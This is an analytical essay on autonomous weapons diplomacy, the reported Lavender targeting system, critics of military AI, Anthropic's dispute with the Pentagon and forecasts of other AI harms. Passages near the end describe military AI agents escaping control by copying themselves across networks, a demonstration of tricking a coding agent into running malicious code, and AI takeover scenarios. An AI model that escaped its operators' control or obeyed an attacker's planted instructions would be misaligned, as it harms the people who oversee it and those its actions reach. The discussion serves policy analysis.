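Diplomats came to the Review Conference with a draft text on autonomous weapons. According to a UN transcript, the chair of the CCW's expert group told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. A month before the adoption, the ICRC had warned states not to narrow the draft's description of autonomous weapons, because all the other provisions depended on it. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute complained to Reuters that the United States and Russia had weakened the September text, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

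States disagreed about what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations, and the chair of the conference suggested a two-year mandate for a legally binding protocol. About a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. The United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument. Britain, France and Germany suggested negotiating an instrument and leaving open whether it would be legally binding, according to a Human Rights Watch campaigner quoted in The Straits Times.

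The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block them. On Monday 16 November, Russia objected to the agenda. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, and the other parties continued informally to get around its veto, according to Politico reporting relayed in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’: UN puts off 'killer robot' rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

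Løvold followed the drafts through the last two days. He works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, and his account reflects that, but Reuters and the Associated Press describe the same outcome. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal for a protocol were in square brackets, which mark wording that states dispute. On Friday afternoon, a new draft offered a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. Supporters then gave up the protocol for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

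At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text on the screen contained a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

On 21 November, negotiators announced that states will "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, but they did not decide whether it will be binding. A group of government experts will report back in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could take a less positive view. A diplomat told Reuters that a protocol at least "remains a possibility" (The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). The ICRC regretted the result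 and repeated its call for a binding treaty.

That diplomat is formally right, but Russia and the United States can still block a protocol in 2028, and nothing in the new mandate makes either less likely to do so. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters such as Ireland and Brazil softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

### Counting opponents and supporters

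Reuters named the United States, Russia and Israel as the main opponents of binding rules. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey had resisted them too. Stop Killer Robots puts the number of opponents at about a dozen, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) in Newsweek.

Counts of supporters vary more because they measure different things. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's figure halfway through the conference, and Reuters reported around 100. The campaign also counts 130 countries that have expressed support to date. At least five of those must be outside the CCW, because it has 128 parties and at least three of them, the United States, Russia and Israel, are opposed. Others had probably declared their support at earlier meetings and did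 not repeat it that week.

Fewer states supported moving to negotiations. In September, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counted 76, of which 70 were parties to the CCW. Agreeing to negotiate now, on a particular text and against American and Russian wishes, is a bigger commitment than calling for an eventual treaty.

NPR wrote that at least 50 states, including France and Germany, wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. This seems to overstate both countries' support for such rules. According to Stanciuc, France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

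The number of parties matters because enough of them together can get round the veto. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a state can propose a new protocol, and the UN Secretary-General then asks every party for its views. If 65 or more agree, a negotiating conference follows, and states outside the CCW can attend, as Stop Killer Robots pointed out in August. The 70 parties that backed negotiations would be enough. But some of them may have meant negotiations that included the major military powers, and a protocol would not bind those powers if they refused to join it.

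### From science fiction to existing law

Opponents of binding rules in 2026 do not seem to have argued publicly that the weapons were science fiction. Campaigners now used the phrase, to say that the weapons were no longer science fiction. Russia did not state its position publicly before the conference, and its delegation reportedly told others that Moscow had not instructed it to accept negotiations. Its reasons are therefore hard to judge, while the American reasons are better documented.

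The United States was already making other arguments before the science fiction argument failed. In *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), it told the CCW experts that the law of war already provided "a robust and coherent system of regulation", and that they could do their work without defining the weapons. In a later submission to the UN, the United States called the question of which weapons to address central, and said that disagreement about it had led states to expect different outcomes.

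American officials may have taken whichever view of definitions slowed the talks, or their view may have changed because the experts had by then begun work on an instrument. Diplomats can discuss a subject without defining it, but they cannot write an instrument that way. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate because states still had basic disagreements. This objection carried less weight after September 2026, when states accepted a common description of the weapons.

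The American working paper of 4 November 2026 relies mainly on other arguments, which Edwards quotes and summarises. It argues that states could adopt non-binding rules faster than a treaty and update them as technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes because it would bind only the countries that ratified it. The paper also says that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomous functions, used properly, could "reduce the risks to civilians".

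Governments can update guidelines more easily than a treaty, but they can also drop them more easily. The complaint about separate regimes applies to any treaty that some countries refuse to join, and in this case the refusal would come largely from the United States itself.

The claim about civilians is Ronald Arkin's old argument, now made by a government that can point to weapons in service. But the United States refers to "autonomy in weapon systems", which can include guidance onto a target that a person has chosen. Evidence that such guidance spares bystanders would not show that a weapon that selects people itself is safe.

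The ICRC answers that existing law does not deal adequately with the specific risks of autonomous weapons. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds repeated the older objection that the weapons could not recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. She also told NPR that letting an algorithm decide who lives is "not something that you can fix with better technology". She was closer than many campaigners to the American view on responsibility. She said that the commander remains accountable for the use of force, which would mean there is no accountability gap if it is always true in practice.

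Military need influenced what governments did more than what their diplomats said. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, according to Stanciuc, a month before American diplomats asked for five more years of talks. Jamming in Ukraine had given armies a practical reason to want drones that work without a signal. Campaigners could hope in 2017 that better evidence would persuade governments to act, but the much better evidence available by 2026 had also shown those governments how useful the weapons could be.

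Also in November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this. In its account of the talks, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent's version does not define "involved". An officer who launches a drone towards a village and lets it select its victims is involved in the decision, so both countries could keep this promise and still deploy the weapons that the campaign wants to ban.

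## 2023 to 2026: critics turn from killer robots to targeting software

While diplomats in Geneva argued about machines that choose their own targets, AI ethics critics wrote more and more about targeting software, which leaves the last step to a person. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza from the start of the war in October 2023.

### How Lavender reportedly works

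Human Rights Watch (2024) based its account of Lavender on press reports, official statements, and a presentation and a book by two Israeli intelligence officers.

The process starts with surveillance of everyone in Gaza. A book by the head of the signals intelligence unit 8200 describes a very similar "target machine" and suggests which data matter. People may look more suspicious if they share a chat group with a suspected militant, or just keep changing their phone or address.

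Software then scores each person on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Engineers label the people the military already suspects and leave everyone else unlabelled. The software finds traits the suspects share and looks for them in the rest of the population. This method, "positive unlabeled learning", needs no confirmed examples of civilians, and Human Rights Watch thinks it relies heavily on guesswork when applied to a whole population. Civilians may share traits with suspects because many of them change their phone and address repeatedly during a war.

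Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target. A lower threshold produces a longer list with more civilians on it, so this may be the most important human decision in the process. Finally, somebody decides whether to attack a particular person. Lavender is one of several tools:

| Tool | Data | What it produces | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Surveillance of Gaza's residents | A score for each person | The threshold, and whether to attack |
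| The Gospel | Surveillance data | A list of buildings and other structures | Whether to attack |
| Where's Daddy? | Phone locations of people already marked as targets | An alert when one of them enters a place, often the family home | Whether to attack there |
| Evacuation monitor | Phone signals across 620 blocks of Gaza | A map of how many people remain in each block | What action and which weapons to use there |

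Israeli officers have said publicly that such tools let them generate as many targets in days as they once did in a year. Peter Asaro had described a similar effect with precision bombs, which made attacks cheaper and so led to longer target lists.

### Twenty seconds and ten per cent

Outsiders know how officers used the list mostly from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) described as the work of independent, left-leaning Israeli journalists. Six Israeli intelligence officers spoke to the journalists. According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the unnamed officers' claims, Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one officer recalled spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that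 the target was male. The system reportedly made "errors" in about 10 per cent of cases.

The 20-second figure is one officer's recollection and may not be typical. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If a tenth of the names were wrong, 3,700 people should not have been on the list, though the military did not necessarily attack everyone listed.

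A low error rate among civilians can still produce a bad list, because civilians greatly outnumber fighters. In a population of a million adults that includes 30,000 fighters, software that marks 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the civilians would list 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians. More than a quarter of the list would be wrong. To cut that to a tenth while still finding as many fighters, the software could mark only about three in every thousand civilians. An officer who hears that a system is "90 per cent accurate" needs to know which of these rates the figure refers to.

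The Israeli military disputes the whole description. The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use any AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts whether somebody is one. It called the supposed system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to check independently that each target is lawful, and commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians before each strike.

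The denial is hard to reconcile with the presentation that Human Rights Watch found. In that February 2023 presentation, Unit 8200's head of AI and data science described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said the military had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology, but could not document when or where the military used any of the tools during the war.

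Both accounts of how long the checks took could be true, since the military described its rules and the officers described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, noted that the military did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The British defence think tank RUSI pointed out that outsiders cannot settle the matter without access to the systems, but RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy. The Conversation reported that supporters of such software argue it makes attacks more accurate and reduces casualties. That could be true of a tool that helps analysts check a target they already have, but it is much less likely when the tool mainly adds names that nobody has time to check.

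### What the AI ethics critics wrote

The AI Now Institute, which Meredith Whittaker co-founded, has done the most sustained work on this. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argued that governments worried too much about the hypothetical danger that AI might help somebody build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that this had "occluded" the use of AI in intelligence, surveillance and targeting, which already endangered civilians' lives. For example, a 2023 American executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Almost no model was that large, so the order did not cover the AI that armed forces were using.

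Khlaaf and her colleagues worried mainly about foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Companies train these models partly on personal data, and attackers can sometimes extract that data by asking the finished model enough questions. An army could use such data to find targets, much as advertisers use it to find customers. They suggested that governments might have to keep personal data out of commercial models and build military systems separately.

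The paper was also partly a forecast. It acknowledges that Lavender and The Gospel are not foundation models, and uses them as a precedent for what might happen with the newer technology. The evidence about foundation models consisted largely of sales pitches, such as a proposal that images from OpenAI's DALL-E could help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield. Sharkey's 2007 warnings about autonomous weapons had rested on much the same kind of evidence. Whittaker nevertheless introduced the paper as an alternative to "crafting solutions for hypothetical harms" in an online post that survives in a copy.

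The forecast soon came partly true. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who previously worked on safety at OpenAI, said in an interview that by August 2026 the US military had confirmed it was using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for targeting through the Maven system. The interview, Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, was about a project of the same name by AI Now and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties. AI Now's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* describes armed forces as "offloading life and death decisions to flawed technologies".

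Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that people should picture a chain of programs, each passing its mistakes to the next, rather than "one AI killer robot", by which she meant a machine with intentions of its own. She called the line between targeting software and autonomous weapons "pretty superficial in practice" because people under pressure tend to accept a computer's recommendations, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

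One of Khlaaf's own examples is more encouraging than she allowed, because it shows that a human check can work. An Associated Press investigation had found that a language model used by the Israeli military mistook the Arabic for "payment" for a reference to a "payload", which put people on a target list. Somebody noticed the mistake, although nobody knows how many similar ones got through. Khlaaf also put the reliability of these systems at 30 to 60 per cent and compared using them to indiscriminate targeting. Lavender's reported figure is much higher but still alarming.

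Other critics have said less about targeting software. Lucy Suchman, who supported a ban on autonomous weapons in 2018, was still discussing killer robots in May 2025, in The Signal's *Terminators*. In the interviewer's paraphrase, she regards the weapons now in use as early prototypes, and thinks using a machine that shoots whatever it has learned to shoot is very different in a crowded city than among tanks. She evidently thought the older issue still mattered after Lavender. Timnit Gebru discussed the technology industry's ties to Israel's campaign in *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. The title refers to AI hype in general, not to the campaign against killer robots.

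In a 2023 article published before the Lavender investigation, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna contrasted wrongful arrests with imagined extinction. They would presumably also object to a system that marks the wrong person for bombing, since it resembles one that marks the wrong person for arrest. This is an inference from their argument, not a statement by either of them.

### Whether the campaign hides the harm

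These complaints suggest an objection to the campaign against killer robots. If campaigners teach the public to fear weapons that operate without humans, a government can reassure people by keeping a human involved. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, has said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male would keep that promise. Fortune made a milder version of the point in 2024, observing that coverage of AI in warfare had focused on "Terminator-style" weapons although other dangers existed.

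The objection that killer robots distract from targeting software is much like AI ethics critics' objection that extinction warnings distract from duller systems that already hurt people. Both objections are weakened because nobody has measured whether attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. Human Rights Watch's work is some evidence that concern about killer robots doesn't reduce attention to targeting software. It had campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2012, and it published its analysis of the targeting software Lavender five months after the +972 investigation.

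The likeness does not extend to remedies. Lavender and an autonomous weapon both compare people with a profile, and an army could make Lavender part of an autonomous weapon by removing the officer's approval. A rule that made this approval meaningful would therefore restrain both. Checking hiring software for bias would do much less to prevent an AI takeover. Critics can also think targeting software deserves more attention without believing that autonomous weapons are impossible or far off, whereas many who dismiss extinction do believe that about superintelligence.

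In one respect the objection does more damage to the weapons campaign than to the extinction warnings. A treaty that bans attacks without human approval might make hastily approved attacks look acceptable. Extinction warnings may distract people from a biased welfare system, but they do not give anyone a legal argument for running one.

Campaigners can reply that they want a rule about human control, not about robots. Human Rights Watch comes close to saying this. It accepts that Israel's tools are not autonomous weapons, but says they present "similar problems", because nobody can check how the software reached its answer and people trust it too much. It also cites a 2022 UN Human Rights Council resolution on the importance of human decisions in the use of force. Noel Sharkey's standard requires time to deliberate, so a twenty-second review would fail it whether the computer was choosing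 a name for a list or steering a drone.

The reply holds in principle, but the text states have been drafting begins with a definition of autonomous weapons, so targeting software would probably need a separate agreement. That agreement would also be harder to enforce. An inspector can at least ask whether a weapon is able to fire by itself, but would need detailed records to know how carefully an officer had looked at a screen.

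Such records may not exist. An American airstrike in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later sent his family a letter of condolence. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting. But when Airwars and The Independent investigated, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. If so, no one could establish afterwards whether the person who approved the strike relied on AI.

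*Mind the Gap* argues that debates about meaningful human control focus on the person who approves the attack and leave out the people who collect and label the data. An enemy could corrupt that data long before an officer saw the software's recommendation, and even a careful officer might not be able to tell.

More than 200 organisations led by Access Now and Amnesty International have asked governments and companies to stop using AI anywhere in the process of finding and attacking targets, according to Gadget Review's *200 Groups Demand Ban on AI in Military Kill Chains*. This simpler demand would remove the need to decide how much human control is enough. It might also prohibit uses that protect civilians, such as Asaro's idea of a gun that would not fire at people it recognises as civilians.

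### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, an AI company that warns of catastrophe, tried to impose a limit that campaigners had wanted for years. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the 2023 extinction statement. Anthropic sold Claude to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, but its contracts ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

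In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which lets the department exclude a supplier it considers a danger to national security. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

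The department's main argument was that a supplier's restrictions could endanger soldiers. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down unexpectedly during important operations. So the Pentagon also feared AI that would not do what its users wanted, although it blamed the manufacturer's rules. Hegseth and Trump publicly accused Anthropic of endangering American lives through ideological posturing.

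Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Its lawyer argued that a government that distrusts a model can stop buying it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer answered that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly.

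Courts have ruled both for and against Anthropic. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company. She accepted that the military should have wide latitude in choosing its suppliers, according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, under a different law, by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to the request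 because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

None of these judges had to decide whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. Anthropic's limit was also narrower than a ban, because it applied only to the company's own customers. Its reason, "not yet reliable enough", is closer to Ronald Arkin's moratorium than to the view that machines should never decide to kill. The refusal did not achieve much, because the Pentagon could go elsewhere. By September, 90 per cent of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, the Pentagon's technology chief told Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

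The limit did not cover targeting software either. American forces began attacking Iran on 28 February, two days after Anthropic's refusal. That morning they struck an elementary school in Minab and killed between 175 and 180 people, most of them girls, according to Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*. Khlaaf puts the number at 160. Gadget Review cites reports that Maven, with Claude built in, identified over 1,000 targets in about 24 hours. Much of the coverage focused on whether Claude had selected the school, which nobody has established. *Kill Chain* looks instead at the military bureaucracy behind the strike, applying the distraction argument to discussion of targeting software as well.

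Little public evidence shows how AI ethics critics judged Anthropic's stand. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed briefs supporting the company, but opposing government retaliation doesn't require endorsing the limit that provoked it. Irion, a law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, has criticised company limits on military surveillance that protect only Americans, a fair objection to Anthropic's second condition. She added that humans, "and not some evil AI", would decide whether to spy on the rest of the world.

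Khlaaf is the best test case because she has spoken about both military AI and Anthropic. She distrusts the company. In spring 2026 she saw "a lot of cracks" in its story that a new model, Mythos, was too powerful to release, according to the AI Now Institute. In August she complained that AI companies had redefined safety to mean whether their systems are autonomous or conscious, while engineers use the word to mean that a system works reliably and harms nobody. She thought this let the companies blame the AI for their own decisions.

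Yet Anthropic's stated reason for refusing autonomous weapons was reliability, which is the kind of safety she wants companies to talk about. She could therefore accept the limit without believing anything else the company says about dangerous AI. She disagrees with Anthropic over weapons because she applies the same standard to targeting software, for which the company was willing to let the Pentagon use Claude as long as a person approved the attack.

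## Testing three explanations against other predicted AI harms

Each explanation for why critics accept the danger of autonomous weapons also predicts which other AI harms they should find credible. If they accept the danger because an army or company they distrust would choose to use the weapons, they should also believe other forecasts in which a distrusted organization chooses to deploy AI. If they accept it because engineers have already demonstrated the parts, or because armies have used similar weapons before, they should also believe forecasts about other systems with demonstrated parts or similar precedents. An explanation that fits only autonomous weapons could easily have been made up afterwards.

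Four predicted harms have these features in different combinations. An "agent" here means an AI system that plans and carries out tasks by itself.

| Predicted harm | Who would choose it? | How concrete is the mechanism? | Is there a military precedent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps someone make a biological weapon | A terrorist or a government | People can describe the steps, but AI's contribution is uncertain | Yes: governments have made such weapons, and a treaty bans them |
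| AI in nuclear command causes a war | A government would install the AI but would not want the war | Very concrete: a false alarm leads to a launch | Yes: computers have already raised false alarms |
| A military AI agent escapes control | A government would build it but would not want the escape | Researchers have demonstrated most steps separately | Partly: computer worms have spread out of control |
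| AI takes over from humanity | Companies would build it, but nobody would want the takeover | People can describe it, but it needs abilities beyond those shown in tests | No |

Anyone filling in such a table already knows roughly what the critics think and could adjust the entries to fit. Two classifications made for other purposes provide a partial check, and both group autonomous weapons with biological weapons and separate them from AI takeover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts biological and autonomous weapons under misuse, where people deliberately cause the harm, and treats AI that pursues the wrong goals as a separate category. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) groups autonomous weapons, AI-designed viruses and nuclear escalation as risks of conflict, and lists losing control to AI under another heading.

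### AI help with biological weapons

Judging by these features, critics should accept the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons more readily than they accepted the danger of killer robots in 2007. Somebody would want the deaths, and governments had already made and banned biological weapons. Yet when Khlaaf and colleagues wrote about AI and weapons of mass destruction in October 2024, they called these themes "hypothetical and narrow". They objected that AI policies rested on an "unproven hypothesis" that more computing power brings unforeseen new abilities. The American order they criticised set a reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, so officials were evidently particularly worried about biology.

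The robotics lecturer Oscar Mendez Maldonado, who also doubted AI takeover, disagreed with them, and his view was the one the human-deployer explanation predicts. He told the Science Media Centre in 2023 that takeover was unlikely with the technology of the time, but that the extinction statement was realistic where it warned about people misusing AI, for example to develop chemical weapons.

The explanation can also account for the AI Now Institute's doubts, because it concerns deployers whom critics distrust. Warnings about biology usually involve a terrorist or a lone novice, and the proposed remedies, such as keeping models' inner workings secret, would give AI companies more control over the technology. People who worry about corporate power therefore have less reason to welcome these warnings than warnings about armies. A fairer test would be how critics respond to a warning about a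 government using AI in a secret biological weapons programme. If they dismissed that too, it would be strong evidence against the explanation.

Or critics may have thought the evidence was poor. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review, concluded that the available studies did not support the popular concerns. Most researchers had tested only AI models' knowledge, and the review called for them to examine the whole chain from obtaining materials to releasing the agent. Paul Scharre had applied a similar standard to *Slaughterbots*.

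Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) later ran the largest experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the usual safety filters.

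Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be chance. AI seemed to help more with the early stages. With AI, 69 per cent of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent without it, and a larger share got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

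A null result from so few successes is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They tested only models from mid-2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones. They also gave the novices a working laboratory, which a terrorist would have to set up. They warn against treating the result as a worst case.

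The trial gives some support to critics' views about novices and the AI of 2025. It cannot explain their scepticism, because Khlaaf and her colleagues had published 16 months earlier. An equivalent test for autonomous weapons would measure how much more harm an army does with them than with piloted drones, but nobody has run one.

### AI in nuclear command

AI in nuclear command has all the features that might matter, and critics do seem to accept the danger. When Noel Sharkey and his colleagues founded ICRAC in 2009, they proposed a ban on putting nuclear weapons on unmanned systems. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) warned that unreliable AI in critical infrastructure could cause strategic mistakes with deadly consequences. They argued that comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are largely unfounded because AI is "not itself a weapon"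 and instead supports or automates decisions. On that reasoning, the danger depends on what people connect AI to, and a nuclear arsenal is about the worst choice. The point about nuclear arsenals is an inference, since they were writing about defence systems in general.

It is easy to follow how automated military decisions could start a war by accident. Whittlestone and Clarke compare such decisions to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs caused a trillion-dollar fall in share prices in about 36 minutes. They add that no authority stands above warring states to enforce a halt. A computer science professor quoted in Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026) described another route, in which AI hacks early warning systems to "convince people to initiate nuclear war". A critic could accept the accidental route and still reject this one, because only this one requires AI that is trying to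 start a war.

Governments have accepted the danger too. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch (Shanahan, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) discusses a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. The article still raises the distraction objection, arguing that researchers and officials are so fixated on AI launching the missiles that they neglect more realistic threats. Because people can raise this objection about a danger that nearly everyone accepts, the objection alone is little evidence of whether they believe the forecast.

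### Military AI agents that escape control

The most informative comparison is a military AI agent that goes out of control in computer networks, because the mechanism is fairly concrete but nobody would want the result. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that two groups have overlooked this danger. They say AI safety researchers describe loss of control too vaguely to be useful, while military AI ethicists concentrate on physical weapons and on questions such as Robert Sparrow's accountability gap.

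They worry more about software than about drones because software can copy itself. A drone that escapes control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, so they compare the result to an industrial accident. But if a software agent spread pieces of itself across many networks, defenders would have to find every piece and could never be sure they had.

Dubber and Lazar's complaint about the ethicists is only partly fair. In the war Sharkey imagined for 2040, commanders lose contact with their tanks, and Liz O'Sullivan worried about a drone that ignores orders to shut down. Dubber and Lazar also consider one runaway machine at a time, whereas Sharkey worried that opposing armies' machines would set each other off, and the limits fuel places on each tank might not prevent that war.

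Dubber and Lazar divide a cyberattack into seven stages, from gathering information to doing the damage, and cite a tool or experiment for each. They admit that the last stage, in which the agent decides for itself what to do, is the weakest, and that in mid-2025 there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed such a fully autonomous agent. They think most of the remaining work is integration, much as Stuart Russell said in 2015 that the components of a weapon just needed to be combined.

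Combining the seven stages can be hard even for an agent that usually succeeds at each one. If it succeeds at each stage 90 per cent of the time, it completes all seven in about 48 per cent of attempts. At 70 per cent a stage, that falls to about 8 per cent. But an agent can attack thousands of computers cheaply, so even 8 per cent might be enough. WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that spread around the world in 2017, did more than $14 billion of damage without any ability to adapt.

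In 2023, Seth Lazar and other philosophers and computer scientists argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Two years later, he and Dubber warned about machines that escape those people's control. He had not accepted the usual extinction scenario, since he and Dubber stress that the danger they describe doesn't require superintelligence. This supports the view that a concrete mechanism makes a forecast easier to accept. But the mechanism may not have been enough by itself, because the agents would be built by governments, which Lazar already saw as a source of risk.

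The AI Now Institute has concentrated on another weakness of agents. In July 2026 it published a demonstration showing that an attacker could trick a coding agent into running malicious code while the agent was checking that code for security holes, The Hacker News reported. Such an agent is dangerous because it obeys the attacker. The finding also complicates Dubber and Lazar's advice that governments build AI defences against rogue agents.

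### General AI takeover

All three explanations predict that critics will reject the idea of a general AI takeover, so the fact that most do does little to show which explanation is right. In a 2021 report, Stop Killer Robots called the *Terminator* idea "unlikely to become a reality in the coming decades if ever at all", according to Prothom Alo's *Will AI really destroy humanity?*. In the autumn of 2026, the science writer Philip Ball called the danger a story that the AI industry had imposed (*We’re all going to die, but not from AI*).

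The case does show how closely the explanations depend on each other. Three sceptical researchers from the American think tank RAND asked in Scientific American whether AI could kill everyone, and left aside whether it would try. That second question doesn't arise with an autonomous weapon, because an army supplies the motive. The human deployer therefore fills in a step of the mechanism that people who predict an AI takeover have to argue for.

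Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations use "existential" risks and a supposed race with China to justify putting AI into defence systems before anyone has shown that it is safe. If they are right, talk of extinction makes unreliable military AI more likely. That gives people who fear autonomous weapons a reason to oppose such talk, though it isn't evidence that extinction is improbable.

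Their own field might even lead them to take the risk of extinction seriously. They admire Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the analysis of nuclear risks. Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. A 1-in-1,000 chance that AI kills everyone within ten years would reach that limit, because each person would face a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade, as Toby Walsh reported for the Australian Human Rights Institute. That is over 100 times Starr's limit. Khlaaf can reply that Hubinger has no sound basis for his estimate, but she then needs grounds for thinking the true chance is below 1 in 1,000.

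### Fielding the weapon and choosing the victim

The human-deployer explanation is also hard to reconcile with one of the critics' own objections. According to this explanation, critics find the danger of autonomous weapons credible because people will deploy them, but critics also object that people will no longer decide whom to kill.

Launching a weapon and later selecting its victim are separate decisions, so a critic can blame an army for leaving the second to a machine. Responsibility is harder to deal with, because critics cannot believe in the danger on the grounds that somebody will be responsible and also complain that nobody can fairly be held responsible. They would do better to say that the danger is credible because somebody will choose to use the weapon, whether or not a court could convict that person.

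Heidy Khlaaf avoids the problem by treating the accountability gap as an excuse. In AI Now Institute's *U.S. military is using AI to help plan Iran air attacks*, she said that relying on AI could let militaries avoid accountability for their mistakes, and called speed "a cover for indiscriminate targeting". On this view, the commander remains responsible throughout and just blames the computer. This keeps the focus on people, but it largely abandons the claim that a machine made the decision.

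Stop Killer Robots shows the opposite tendency. Prothom Alo reports that the campaign dismissed the *Terminator* but also called giving machines power over life and death an existential risk. "Existential" could refer to extinction or to the loss of something essential in how people treat each other. In both senses, the main danger is the machine's decision, whereas Khlaaf would focus on the general.

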